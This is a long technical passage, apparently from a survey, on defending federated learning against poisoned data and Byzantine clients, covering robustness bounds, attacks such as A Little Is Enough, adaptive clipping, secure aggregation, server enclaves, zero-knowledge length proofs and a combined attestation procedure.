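Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's robustness with a single number. Let $S$ be the $n - f$ honest clients and $\bar u_S$ the average of their updates. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ of a rule $F$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert u_i - \bar u_S \rVert^2$$

whatever the updates are and whichever clients are honest. The left side is the squared error, and the sum on the right measures how widely the honest updates are spread. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n - 2f)$, which grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$.

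With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the minimum coefficient is 0.125. The bounds that Bareilles and colleagues proved put Krum's coefficient between 1.2 and 6.6. *Fixing by Mixing* had put the upper bound at 6.75. If Multi-Krum averages 90 updates, its coefficient is between 0.5 and 2.6. Krum can hardly do well by this measure even with few attackers, because it selects a single client's update, which is usually some distance from the average.

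#### A limit on training

These errors carry over to the trained model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, give a standard lower bound. In their setting, each client sends one gradient per round. Let $g_i$ be client $i$'s gradient on its own data and $\bar g$ the average over the set $\mathcal{H}$ of honest clients. Two numbers, $G$ and $B$, describe the heterogeneity:

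$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert g_i - \bar g \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \bar g \rVert^2 \quad \text{for every model}$$

$G$ is the disagreement that remains even at the best shared model, where $\bar g = 0$. $B$ describes disagreement that shrinks as the model improves. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest value of $\lVert \bar g \rVert^2$ that an algorithm guarantees, on average, for its final model. No algorithm can give such a guarantee for every problem of this kind unless

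$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

For $n = 100$, $G = 1$ and $B = 0$, the minimum error is 0.03 with ten malicious clients and 0.19 with 30. If $B = 1$, the minimum with 30 malicious clients rises to 0.75, and no guarantee is possible once a third of the clients are malicious. Heterogeneity therefore raises the minimum error, which more training rounds cannot reduce, and lowers the number of attackers that any method can tolerate.

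In ordinary federated learning, each client takes many steps per round and moves towards its own best model before it sends an update. This probably makes honest updates differ more than single gradients would, but the bound does not directly cover this case.

### Attacks that look like honest variation

The attack A Little Is Enough, which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg published in 2019, uses the room that heterogeneity leaves. As Karimireddy and colleagues describe it, the attack adds a small, consistent bias at every step, which is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates. For each parameter $j$, the malicious clients estimate the honest updates' average $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and send

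$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j$$

where $z$ is small enough that many honest values are at least as far from the average.

Suppose eight honest clients send $-1$, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 for one parameter. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.15. Two malicious clients each send $-0.15$, one standard deviation below the average. The table shows what the server gets if it trims two values from each end, and what happens if the malicious clients send an extreme value instead.

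| Malicious values | Plain average | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $-0.15$ | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| $-50$ | $-9.20$ | 0.50 |

The plausible value does almost three-quarters as much damage to the trimmed mean as the extreme one, yet it doesn't stand out among the ten numbers. It also damages the trimmed mean more than the plain average, because the server drops two high honest values along with the two low ones, and one of the malicious values survives.

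Early in training, this bias may only slow progress, because honest clients' updates point in broadly the same direction. Near the end, the average of those updates shrinks towards zero, but the differences between them remain because each client's update fits the model to its own data. A bias proportional to those differences then outweighs the honest average, and training converges to the wrong model.

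An attacker can do this without forging updates. Bouaziz and colleagues' poisoned images, described earlier, imitated the A Little Is Enough attack so closely that training collapsed under plain averaging and ordinary gradient descent.

Attackers have since tried to work out the shape of the region that a defence accepts. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) classifies defences by how hard the boundary of that region is. The trimmed mean, the median and Multi-Krum have a hard boundary and exclude any update or value beyond it. Other defences have softer boundaries and give suspicious updates less weight.

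The attack uses the server's update from the previous round as an estimate of the region's centre. Against hard boundaries, it looks for an update that points in nearly the same direction as the centre but is at least a set distance from it, then changes some of the signs. Over many rounds, the centre moves, and the accepted region moves with it. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* tests the attack on three image datasets against 13 ways of combining updates and calls it a significant threat to all kinds of robust federated learning.

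In the published version of this attack, the attacker writes its updates directly, so an attested attacker could only imitate it with poisoned data. The only information the attack needs about the other clients is the previous round's combined update, which any client can calculate from two successive models.

### When attackers can only poison data

Robust aggregation rules are designed for clients that can send any update. If attestation works, malicious clients can only choose their data, so a rule that discards honest updates to guard against attacks that attestation already prevents may do more harm than good.

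Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that this can happen. In their setting, malicious clients change labels but not inputs, and train exactly as agreed. The argument depends on two distances:

- $\xi$ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the honest average.
- $A$ is the largest distance between any poisoned client's gradient and the honest average.

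A Byzantine client can make $A$ as large as it likes, but a client that only changes labels often cannot. In softmax regression, a simple model that sorts examples into classes, the part of the gradient for class $k$ from an example with inputs $x$ is

$$-x\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y = k] - p_k\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[y = k]$ is 1 if the label is $k$ and 0 otherwise. The bracket is always between $-1$ and 1, so no label can make the gradient longer than the inputs allow. Peng and colleagues also measured $A$ in small neural networks and found that it stayed limited there too.

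They then proved that the error that remains after long training is of these orders:

$$\text{plain average: } \Big(\frac{f}{n}\Big)^2 A^2 \qquad\qquad \text{trimmed mean: } \Big(\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)^2 \xi^2$$

No practical rule can guarantee an error below the order of $(f/n)^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)$. If the honest clients differ so much that $\xi$ is about as large as $A$, the plain average reaches this minimum for any number of malicious clients. The trimmed mean comes close only when attackers are few. The factor multiplying $A^2$ is 0.010 for the average and 0.016 for the trimmed mean with 10% malicious clients, but 0.16 and 4 with 40%.

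In the experiments, the best aggregation rule depended on how much the clients' data differed. One of ten clients flipped its labels, either by the rule $y \to 9 - y$ or to the label with the lowest probability under the current model. When all clients had similar MNIST images, plain averaging was clearly the worst method for softmax regression, which agrees with the result of Yin and colleagues. With moderately different data, two robust rules other than the trimmed mean did best. When each client held a single digit, plain averaging did best. The trimmed mean failed in that setting when the clients trained neural networks, probably because it discards extreme values, and the client with all the 3s sends such values for every parameter that matters for recognising a 3.

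Few real federations are that extreme. A hospital that treats only one disease would come close, but most hospitals treat some of the same diseases. Peng and colleagues also did not test backdoors, and a low average error gives little assurance that a model has none.

#### Limits on the poisoned data

The case for plain averaging collapses if the attacker can choose its inputs freely, because long inputs make long gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, assume that malicious clients follow the protocol but may train on any data whatever. They proved that the error is then at least of the order

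$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ is the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, and $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They also proved that a trimmed mean keeps the error to the same order even against clients that send arbitrary updates, if each client smooths its gradients over time with momentum. A defence built for the stronger attack therefore costs nothing, in order of magnitude, against the weaker one.

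These results apply to losses that gradient descent can minimise reliably, which does not include most deep networks. They are compatible with the results of Peng and colleagues, who limit how far a poisoned gradient can deviate. Which analysis fits depends on the attested program. If it accepts any numbers as inputs, $A$ is unbounded and the server needs a robust rule. If it enforces a valid range for inputs or clips each example's gradient to length $C$, $A$ is at most $2C$, and plain averaging becomes defensible when clients are very different.

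Server-side clipping keeps every update within $2C$ of any average of clipped honest updates, even when an attestation is forged. But it also shortens some honest updates, which adds an error that Peng and colleagues' analysis does not include.

#### Performance on new data

Poisoned data and forged updates may affect a model's performance on new examples differently, even if they cause similar errors on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) studied how each affects the generalisation error, the gap between a model's error on training data and on new examples. They measured how much the model's loss can change when one honest client replaces one training example, because a model that depends heavily on single examples tends to do worse on new ones.

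Robust rules can make training sensitive to a single example because they select which gradients to use. Suppose a rule averages the two closest of three gradients, and the clients send 0, $-1$ and 0.99. The closest pair is 0 and 0.99, so the result is about 0.5. If the first client changes one example and its gradient becomes $-0.02$, the closest pair is $-0.02$ and $-1$, and the result is about $-0.5$. A malicious client can arrange its data to make two pairs almost equally close, as in this example.

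Boudou and colleagues analysed SMEA, a rule that averages the $n - f$ gradients that vary least. For convex losses, poisoned data adds sensitivity of the order $f/(n-f)$, while Byzantine clients add at least the order of $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$ when at least a third of the clients are malicious. The two expressions are 0.67 and 1.41 with 40 malicious clients out of 100, and 0.96 and 4.95 with 49. The paper does not prove a gap in order of magnitude for smaller malicious shares. However, in a simulation with 15 clients, Byzantine attacks did more harm than the worst data poisoning at every number of attackers from one to seven.

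Byzantine clients do more damage than poisoned clients partly because they can react to other clients' messages. In the proof, they send something completely different as soon as the messages reveal that an honest client has changed one example. Poisoned clients cannot do this, because Boudou and colleagues assume that they choose their data before training and keep it. A dataset commitment enforces that assumption, but code attestation alone does not.

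The result is compatible with the 2022 equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues, in which poisoned data can produce any final model that a converging gradient attack can. That theorem assumes the server sums the clients' gradients, whereas Boudou and colleagues study a robust rule and attacks that need not converge. They also measure sensitivity to single examples instead of the final model.

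Boudou and colleagues advise operators who use cryptographic proofs of correct training to combine them with a robust aggregation rule. The same advice applies to hardware attestation.

### Clipping before a robust rule

Many experiments with robust rules clip the updates first, but Allouah and colleagues proved that clipping at a fixed threshold removes the guarantee of any robust rule that follows it.

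Suppose the clipping threshold is 1 and four honest clients send 9.9, 10, 10 and 10.1. These values nearly agree, so a robust rule has to return something very close to 10. Clipping reduces all four to 1, so the rule returns 1. The squared error is 81, while the average squared distance between the honest values and their mean is 0.005, so $\kappa$ would have to be at least 16,200. The same spread around 1,000 would require an even larger $\kappa$, so no fixed $\kappa$ is enough.

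Losing the guarantee does not always ruin training, because the clipped result still points in the right direction. In tests with ten honest and three malicious clients, whose data differed extremely from one client to another, a fixed clipping threshold of 2 helped a trimmed mean withstand clients that reversed their gradients but failed completely against clients that flipped their labels. Attestation would prevent the gradient reversal, but an attested client could still flip its labels.

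#### An adaptive threshold

Allouah and colleagues propose Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC), which sets the threshold anew in each round:

1. The server sorts the updates by length, from longest to shortest.
2. It calculates $k = \lfloor 2\,\frac{f}{n}\,(n-f) \rfloor$, rounding down.
3. It sets $C$ to the length of update number $k + 1$ in the sorted list.
4. It clips the $k$ longer updates to $C$ and applies the robust rule to all $n$.

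In the ten-hospital example from the section on clipping, the seven honest updates have lengths 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.0, and the three malicious ones have length 100. Here $k = \lfloor 2 \times 0.3 \times 7 \rfloor = 4$, so the server clips the four longest updates, which are the three malicious ones and the longest honest one, to the length of the fifth-longest, 2.5.

As long as $f$ is below $n/2$, malicious clients cannot raise this threshold above the length of the longest honest update, because $k$ is at least $f$ and the $k + 1$ longest updates therefore include at least one honest one. Malicious clients can still lower the threshold by sending very short updates. In the example, it would fall to 0.8, and the server would shorten four of the seven honest updates.

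ARC preserves the robust rule's guarantee, though in a weaker form. If the rule has coefficient $\kappa$, clipping with ARC first gives a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa + \frac{2f}{n-2f}$$

which is never more than $3\kappa$. When the honest updates are all close to 10, the threshold is close to 10 too, and clipping hardly changes them.

#### What adaptive clipping achieved

ARC has a weaker worst-case guarantee, but it did much better in experiments where clients had very different data. Allouah and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 17 clients, one of them malicious, and tried five attacks against each rule. The table shows the percentage accuracy under the most damaging attack. Without a malicious client, plain averaging reached 76.5% on the less varied data and 70% on the more varied data.

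| Rule | Less varied data, no clipping | Less varied data, ARC | More varied data, no clipping | More varied data, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |

One attacker among 17 clients reduced accuracy under two standard rules almost to chance, and ARC recovered most of the lost accuracy. Even without clipping, the rules had been strengthened by mixing each update with its nearest neighbours to reduce the effect of heterogeneity. The accuracies slightly overstate every method's performance because they are the highest reached during training, not the final ones.

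ARC made little difference when clients had similar data and attackers were few. On MNIST with moderately different data and ten honest clients, results were comparable with and without ARC for up to three malicious clients. With seven, accuracy stayed above 80% with ARC but fell below 40% without clipping.

The improvement depends on a good starting point. ARC guarantees that the combined gradient is never longer than the longest honest one, so attackers cannot move a model far in the wrong direction if its honest gradients start small. The lower bound on training error allows for any starting point, and Allouah and colleagues proved that ARC can beat it when the initial gradients are small and the malicious share is close to the maximum that other methods tolerate. When they multiplied good starting parameters by five, the advantage disappeared and accuracy fell to about 10%. Training from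 that start also failed without any attackers.

A server that uses ARC needs the original length of every update. If the attested program has clipped each update to a fixed length, the server receives only the clipped versions, and an adaptive threshold cannot restore the original lengths. In the example with honest values near 10, the server would receive four 1s, set its threshold to 1, and make the same error as before.

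## Robust aggregation when individual updates are hidden

Norm clipping at the server, the trimmed mean, the median and Krum all need the individual updates. Secure aggregation hides those updates from the server to protect the clients' data, so an operator who wants both privacy and protection from poisoning has to find a way to make the two work together.

In a common form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have the values 1.0, 1.1 and $-50$ for some parameter. After masking, they might send 151.0, $-308.9$ and 110.0. The masks cancel in the sum, so the server gets $-47.9$. That total may look suspicious, but the server cannot tell which client's value is the outlier, so it cannot trim it.

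Clipping the combined update does little to limit a malicious client's influence. Suppose 99 honest clients send $(1, 0)$ and a malicious one sends $(0, 1000)$. The average is $(0.99, 10)$, and clipping it to length 1 gives about $(0.10, 0.995)$, which points almost entirely in the attacker's direction. Clipping each update to length 1 before averaging would have given $(0.99, 0.01)$.

The server could instead divide the clients into groups, use secure aggregation within each group, and apply a robust rule to the group averages, as in the bucketing method of Karimireddy and colleagues. Larger groups hide each client's update better, but they let each attacker spoil a larger number of honest updates. With 100 clients in ten groups, five malicious clients in different groups corrupt half the averages, so no rule that uses only the averages can work.

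An attested training program can clip its own update before masking it, although a client with a forged attestation can skip the clipping. Because masking hides $u_i$ from the server, the server cannot compare $u_i$ with the hash in the quote. The program therefore has to mask the update inside the TEE and sign a hash of the masked version.

Designers can limit malicious updates without relying on the clients' hardware by running the robust aggregation rule in a server enclave or by using cryptography to check updates without revealing them.

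### Robust rules in a server enclave

With a server enclave, clients first check the enclave's attestation and then send it encrypted updates. The enclave decrypts them, applies the aggregation rule and releases only the result. *SEAR* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is an early system of this kind, built on Intel's SGX. SGX processors at the time had little protected memory, so SEAR has two ways of storing the updates and uses only a sample of the data to look for Byzantine clients. On a local network, it was four to six times faster than an earlier secure aggregation system that had no protection against Byzantine clients.

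The enclave can run almost any aggregation rule because it works on decrypted updates. However, the results of some rules reveal information about individual clients. Krum, for example, outputs one client's complete update, so publishing the result exposes that client's update.

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) also uses enclaves on the clients, so that clients can examine one another's models without being able to copy them. The system is mainly for groups of institutions such as hospitals. Each client's enclave runs the other clients' models on that client's data and compares how the neurons in their hidden layers respond. Rieger and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot add a backdoor without changing how some neurons behave, even if the model still gives normal answers on ordinary images. The clients report which models look suspicious. An enclave on the server groups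 similar reports to limit the effect of dishonest ones, then averages the accepted models.

CrowdGuard identified every poisoned and honest model in a wide range of tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, including some in which clients had different data. It assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, both overall and in each round. A malicious client can run the genuine inspection program on misleading data, so the reports need robust aggregation just as the updates do. A client took 29.5 seconds on average to examine 20 models. If the time grows in proportion to the number of models, examining 100 would take about two and a half minutes per round.

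CrowdGuard also makes privacy depend on the clients' hardware. A hospital that breaks into its own enclave could read the other hospitals' models, whereas in SEAR it would have to break into the server's enclave.

### A host that chooses the inputs

The company that runs the server still controls everything around the enclave, including the network connection, disk and power. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a malicious host can exploit this without changing the enclave's code. It can drop encrypted updates before they reach the enclave. It can also restart the enclave from an old copy of its saved state (a rollback) and make it repeat a step.

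Wu and colleagues tested two attacks by the host on a system in which every client is honest. In the first, the host let only 20 of the 50 selected clients through. In the second, it kept out clients that had a certain kind of data, such as pictures of trucks. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent. For the second attack, it shows accuracy on the excluded kind of data only.

| Host's attack | CIFAR-10, one enclave | CIFAR-10, DIST-FL | FEMNIST, one enclave | FEMNIST, DIST-FL |
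|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer clients | 72.0 | 86.6 | 74.0 | 82.4 |
| Certain clients excluded | 12.5 | 84.0 | 15.2 | 81.6 |

The exact figures are uncertain because the paper reports 30 training rounds in one place and 500 or 1,000 in another, and its description of FEMNIST fits a different dataset, one of clothing pictures. But the failure on trucks is unsurprising, since a model can hardly learn to recognise something it is never trained on.

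A host that works with malicious clients can also break the assumption about $f$ on which every robust rule depends. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the enclave draws 50 at random, about five of them malicious. The enclave uses a trimmed mean that drops a fifth of the values from each end, or ten out of 50, so five attackers should be harmless. But clients often lose their connection, so the enclave accepts as few as 20 updates. The host delivers all five malicious updates and only 15 honest ones. The enclave now drops four values from each end, so at least one malicious value can survive.

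With rollback, the host can also repeat the random draw until it gets a favorable result. About one draw in 22 includes at least eight of the ten malicious clients, which would make up at least 40% of the 20 updates. About one in 1,700 includes all ten, which would make up half of the updates, and no rule that uses only the updates can withstand that. The enclave's attestation stays genuine because the approved code ran on the inputs it received. Wu and colleagues mention the danger of selecting a malicious majority but did not test it.

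Rollback threatens privacy too. Suppose the enclave averages $k$ updates and releases $G_1$. The host rolls it back, withholds client $j$'s update and gets a second average, $G_2$. It can then calculate the missing update:

$$u_j = k\,G_1 - (k-1)\,G_2$$

If three clients send 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 with the third client and 1.5 without it. Anyone who sees both averages and knows the number of clients can compute the third client's update as $3 \times 3 - 2 \times 1.5 = 6$.

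Wu and colleagues examined five earlier designs that put the server in a TEE. The host could choose the inputs in all of them and repeat the aggregation in four, though three of the five designs assumed that the host would follow the protocol.

### Several enclaves and a shared ledger

DIST-FL uses $2g + 1$ servers, each with its own enclave, and assumes that at most $g$ of the hosts are malicious. The servers share a ledger to which they can add entries but from which they cannot remove any. In each round, one server acts as leader:

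1. The leader's enclave draws a random number, from which all the servers calculate the same list of clients. The ledger records the number, so a host cannot ask for another draw.
2. The selected clients train and send encrypted updates to the servers.
3. The leader tells the other servers which updates it has. They send it any that it lacks, and each confirms when it has done so.
4. Once $g + 1$ servers have confirmed, the leader's enclave combines the updates. At least one of those servers is honest, so the leader cannot quietly leave out an update that the honest server received.
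5. The leader records the encrypted result on the ledger before anyone can read it. If a host rolls its enclave back and repeats the calculation, the ledger already has a result for that round.

The ledger stores the combined update instead of all the individual ones, which saves a lot of communication. In a test on 50 cloud machines in three cities, DIST-FL took about 2,350 seconds to reach 84% accuracy, roughly twice the 1,210 seconds that a single unprotected enclave took. A version in which the servers agreed on every individual update had reached only 33% after 2,480 seconds, and one that used cryptography instead of enclaves had reached 39% after 2,097 seconds. The paper's headline figure of six times the throughput is relative to alternatives like these last two.

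Wu and colleagues also suggest a faster version in which the leader doesn't wait for the missing updates, but this would give a malicious host back some of its power to choose the inputs. Even in the full version, a malicious leader can stall a round. The design assumes that nobody can read an enclave's memory, so it does not protect against physical attacks on TEEs. It also relies entirely on the robust rule to handle malicious clients.

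### Proving that a hidden update is short

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within a length limit without revealing the update. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) combines such proofs with pairwise masks. The client sends its masked update, a commitment to the unmasked update, and proofs that the unmasked update is within the limit and that the client masked it correctly. An honest client clips its update before masking it, and the server can reject a client that cannot prove its update is within the limit. If the limit $C$ is on the update's length and the server weights all $n$ clients equally, $f$ malicious clients can move the average by at most $fC/n$, the same bound as when the server does the clipping.

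ACORN supports several kinds of limit, but to reproduce norm clipping, the client has to prove a limit on the L2 norm of the whole update. The same limit applied to each value separately is much looser. If an update has 250,000 values and each can be as large as 0.01, its L2 norm can reach $0.01 \times \sqrt{250{,}000} = 5$.

The protocol has two versions. In ACORN-detect, the server detects that someone cheated but may have to abandon the round. *Armadillo* (2025), which describes a later protocol, points out that ACORN-detect therefore cannot guarantee a result, so a single attacker could halt training by cheating in every round. ACORN-robust identifies the cheating clients and excludes them. Clients that share a mask each commit to it, and the server compares the commitments. If they differ, one of the two clients cheated. Clients make some of these commitments before they learn who their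 partners are, because two malicious partners could otherwise agree on a false mask.

The table shows how much data each client sends per round when it proves that every value in its update is within a limit. The third column gives the share of clients that may be malicious, which is also the share that may drop out.

| Clients | Values per update | Malicious or dropping out (%) | No protection | Secure aggregation alone | ACORN-detect | ACORN-robust |
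|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 5 | 31 KB | 45 KB | 47 KB | 365 KB |
| 1,000 | 262,144 | 5 | 705 KB | 1,030 KB | 1,032 KB | 1,350 KB |
| 1,000 | 262,144 | 33 | 705 KB | 1,062 KB | 1,064 KB | 14 MB |

The proofs in ACORN-detect add almost no communication, whereas an earlier system, RoFL, needed more than 51 MB for the larger update. Computation is the greater burden. A laptop needed just under 80 seconds for an update with 250,000 values, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of values. A LoRA update with four million values might therefore take about 20 minutes per round on a laptop, and probably longer on a phone.

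Two servers that don't share information can do the same job with less overhead. Each client splits its update into two random-looking vectors that add up to it and sends one to each server. *PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) checks the exact length of an update split this way. For long vectors, the check adds a few percent to the communication, whereas earlier methods multiplied it by 16 to 32. But according to *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues), when a server is malicious, four well-known systems that check hidden inputs (Prio, Prio+, Elsa and Whisper) mainly guarantee privacy and do not guarantee that the inputs are valid. A malicious server could then help a malicious client by letting an overlong update through.

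These proofs need a limit that the client knows in advance. A limit based on the median length requires the servers to compare hidden lengths. *SLVR* (2025) describes a protocol in which several servers jointly calculate the length of each hidden update, sort the lengths and accept only updates shorter than a chosen multiple of the median. The servers also test each client's model on data from other clients.

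### Proving that the server excluded outliers

In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026), by contrast, the server sees every update, so clients have no privacy from it, but it must prove to everyone else that it applied the robust rule correctly.

Each client scales its update to an agreed length and publishes commitments to the scaled update and the original length on a public board where nobody can delete anything. The server checks that the scaled updates have the agreed length and adds them to get a reference vector $r$. It then measures how closely the direction of each scaled update $u_i$ matches that of $r$, excludes updates that score below a threshold $T$, and averages the rest. The server proves that it carried out each step correctly without revealing which clients it excluded, or how many. A verifier also checks that the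 proofs include every valid commitment on the board, which prevents the server from dropping an honest client's submission, the attack that DIST-FL is designed to prevent.

The choice of rule reflects what is cheap to prove. Sorting values for a median, or comparing every pair of updates for Krum, requires a great many comparisons, and each comparison of hidden numbers is expensive. The rule here needs only one main comparison per client. The server proves that the cosine of the angle between $r$ and $u_i$ is at least $T$ by showing that

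$$\langle r, u_i \rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle r, u_i \rangle^2 \ge T^2\, \lVert r \rVert^2\, \lVert u_i \rVert^2$$

which avoids division and square roots.

The simpler rule still worked well. Lesaignoux and colleagues tested it against six attacks, none of them a backdoor, on three datasets with 10% to 40% of clients malicious. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the median, 4.1 for Krum, and 1.8 for an earlier method by the same team that is impractical to prove. An attested attacker could carry out at least one of the six attacks, label flipping, and the rule identified almost all of the clients that did so.

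The rule also ignores an update's length, and the final average restores each accepted update to its original length without a cap. At the threshold of 0.903 used to time the proofs, an accepted update can have a sideways component equal to 43% of its length. An attacker could forge an update that points roughly the right way but is 100 times as long as the others. The system would also need a length limit, which the experiments did not include.

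In the tests, the proofs took minutes to produce and check, and were hundreds of megabytes in size. Their size and the computation they require grow with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of clients. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider this acceptable for projects such as shared medical imaging, where collecting the data takes far longer.

### Robust rules on encrypted updates

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to provide privacy, robustness and proof of correct aggregation together. It uses two or more servers and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. All the servers must cooperate to decrypt anything, so one honest server can prevent the others from reading the updates.

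Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers decrypt some intermediate results after they have been multiplied by a random number $r$. The servers create $r$ jointly so that none of them knows it, and each client multiplies its update by an encrypted copy of $r$. To sort two clients' values $a$ and $b$ for the trimmed mean, the servers decrypt $r(a - b)$, whose sign shows which value is larger. For Krum, they decrypt squared distances multiplied by $r^2$, which are in the same order as the real distances. Each server checks the others' calculations against commitments the clients published, and an honest server refuses to help with decryption if a check fails.

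With a simple limit on each value, PRoVeFL took 0.73 seconds per client and 3.5 seconds per server for 200 clients and 500,000 parameters, compared with 38 and 31 seconds for ELSA, an earlier two-server system. The full robust rules were much more demanding. The table shows the communication in gigabytes for two servers and a small model with 100,000 parameters.

| Clients | Norm check | FLTrust | Trimmed mean | Krum |
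|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0.53 | 5.9 | 26.2 |

The last figure for Krum looks too low, since doubling the number of clients quadruples the number of pairs. Checking the results could also take a lot of computation. Kasyap and colleagues describe the amount of computation as independent of the number of clients, but for Krum the protocol checks every parameter for every pair of clients. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, that comes to 495 million checks.

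On CIFAR-10, the encrypted rules kept the model's accuracy close to 90% with up to 40% of clients malicious. However, one of the two attacks was a backdoor, and ordinary accuracy does not measure whether a backdoor worked.

The published design does not fully protect privacy. A client commits to each value $u$ by publishing $g^u$, where $g$ is publicly known, without adding any randomness. If the client rounds its values to 16 bits, anyone can find $u$ by trying all 65,536 possibilities. VerifiableFL salts its dataset commitments, and the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues includes a random number in its commitments, to prevent this kind of guessing.

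The random multiplier also hides too little when the servers run FLTrust. They decrypt each value of the client's update multiplied by $r$ and by the matching value of the server's own update. Since they know the server's update, they can divide it out. Suppose the client's update is $(3, 4)$, the server's is $(1, 2)$ and $r = 7$. The servers see $(21, 56)$, divide by $(1, 2)$, and get $(21, 28)$, which has the same direction as $(3, 4)$. They do not learn the update's length, but the direction may be enough to reconstruct some of the training data. The paper's privacy proof covers each value separately and does not account for the multiplier they share. Kasyap and colleagues add random noise to guard against clients that collude with a server, but they keep it small enough to preserve the order of the values, so it would blur the direction only slightly.

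### Enclaves and proofs compared

| System | Who can see a client's update | What clients and operators must trust | Rules it can run | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAR | The server's enclave | The processor, and a host that does not drop or replay inputs | Most rules | 4 to 6 times faster than an earlier secure aggregation system |
| DIST-FL | The servers' enclaves | The processors and more than half of the hosts | Most rules | About twice the training time of one enclave |
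| ACORN | Nobody else | The cryptography; for ACORN-robust, also a server that follows the protocol | A fixed limit on length or on each value | Under 80 seconds per client for 250,000 values |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | The server | The server for privacy, the cryptography for correctness | Exclusion by direction | Minutes of computation and hundreds of megabytes |
| PRoVeFL | Nobody else, if the gaps are closed | At least one of the servers | Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust and similar rules | 2.3 GB for a trimmed mean with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters |

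Enclaves are the only practical way to run a full robust aggregation rule on a large model with many clients. A phone only has to check an attestation and encrypt its update. But an attacker who breaks into the enclave can read every update and choose the result. This risk is easier to manage when the enclave is on the server rather than on the clients, because a cloud company can guard a few servers.

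ACORN's limit on update length holds even if an attacker extracts every hardware key, but it is the weakest of these defences against poisoned data. An attested client can send a poisoned update as short as an honest one and truthfully prove that it meets the limit. The server learns nothing else about that client's update.

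## How to combine attestation, clipping and robust aggregation

A server can apply all three defences in sequence to the same updates. It first uses attestation to decide which updates enter the round, then clips the admitted updates and combines them with a robust aggregation rule. A client with perfect attestation evidence gets no extra weight and is not exempt from clipping or robust aggregation, because its data may still be poisoned.

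Clipping and robust aggregation are still needed after attestation, because attestation can detect clients that run the wrong program but not a hospital that runs the right one on relabelled scans. *SecFL* (Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) describes a system in which clients train inside enclaves and check one another's attestations. Its claim that this can detect all malicious clients is true only of those that run the wrong program.

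### The procedure

Before training starts, the operator publishes the measurement $M$ of the approved program and registers each client's device. If the clients' data are stable enough, each client also registers a commitment $c_i$ to its dataset. The operator sets a maximum update length $C$ and a number $k$ of values to trim from each end. In round $t$, the server picks $n$ clients at random and sends each one the model $w_t$ and a fresh nonce. When the updates come back, it does the following:

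1. It checks the signature, firmware version, measurement and nonce in each client's quote. It also hashes the model it sent and the update it received, and compares both hashes with those in the quote. It rejects any update that fails.
2. It keeps at most one update from each registered device.
3. It compares the dataset commitment in the quote with the registered $c_i$ and rejects the update if they differ. The clients that remain form the admitted set $A_t$.
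4. It clips every admitted update to length $C$, which gives $u'_i$.
5. It combines all the clipped updates with equal weights, for example with a trimmed mean:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \mathrm{TrimmedMean}_k\big(\{u'_i : i \in A_t\}\big)$$

6. It adds the quotes, the hashes of the updates, the admitted set, the settings and a hash of the new model to a log that nobody can edit.

The table shows what the server may conclude after each step.

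| Step | What the server may conclude | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify | If the hardware is sound, the approved program produced this update from the current model in this round | The data are poisoned, or the attacker has extracted a signing key |
| 2. One per device | No device counts twice | One person owns many devices |
| 3. Compare data | The client trained on the dataset it registered | The client poisoned the dataset before registering it |
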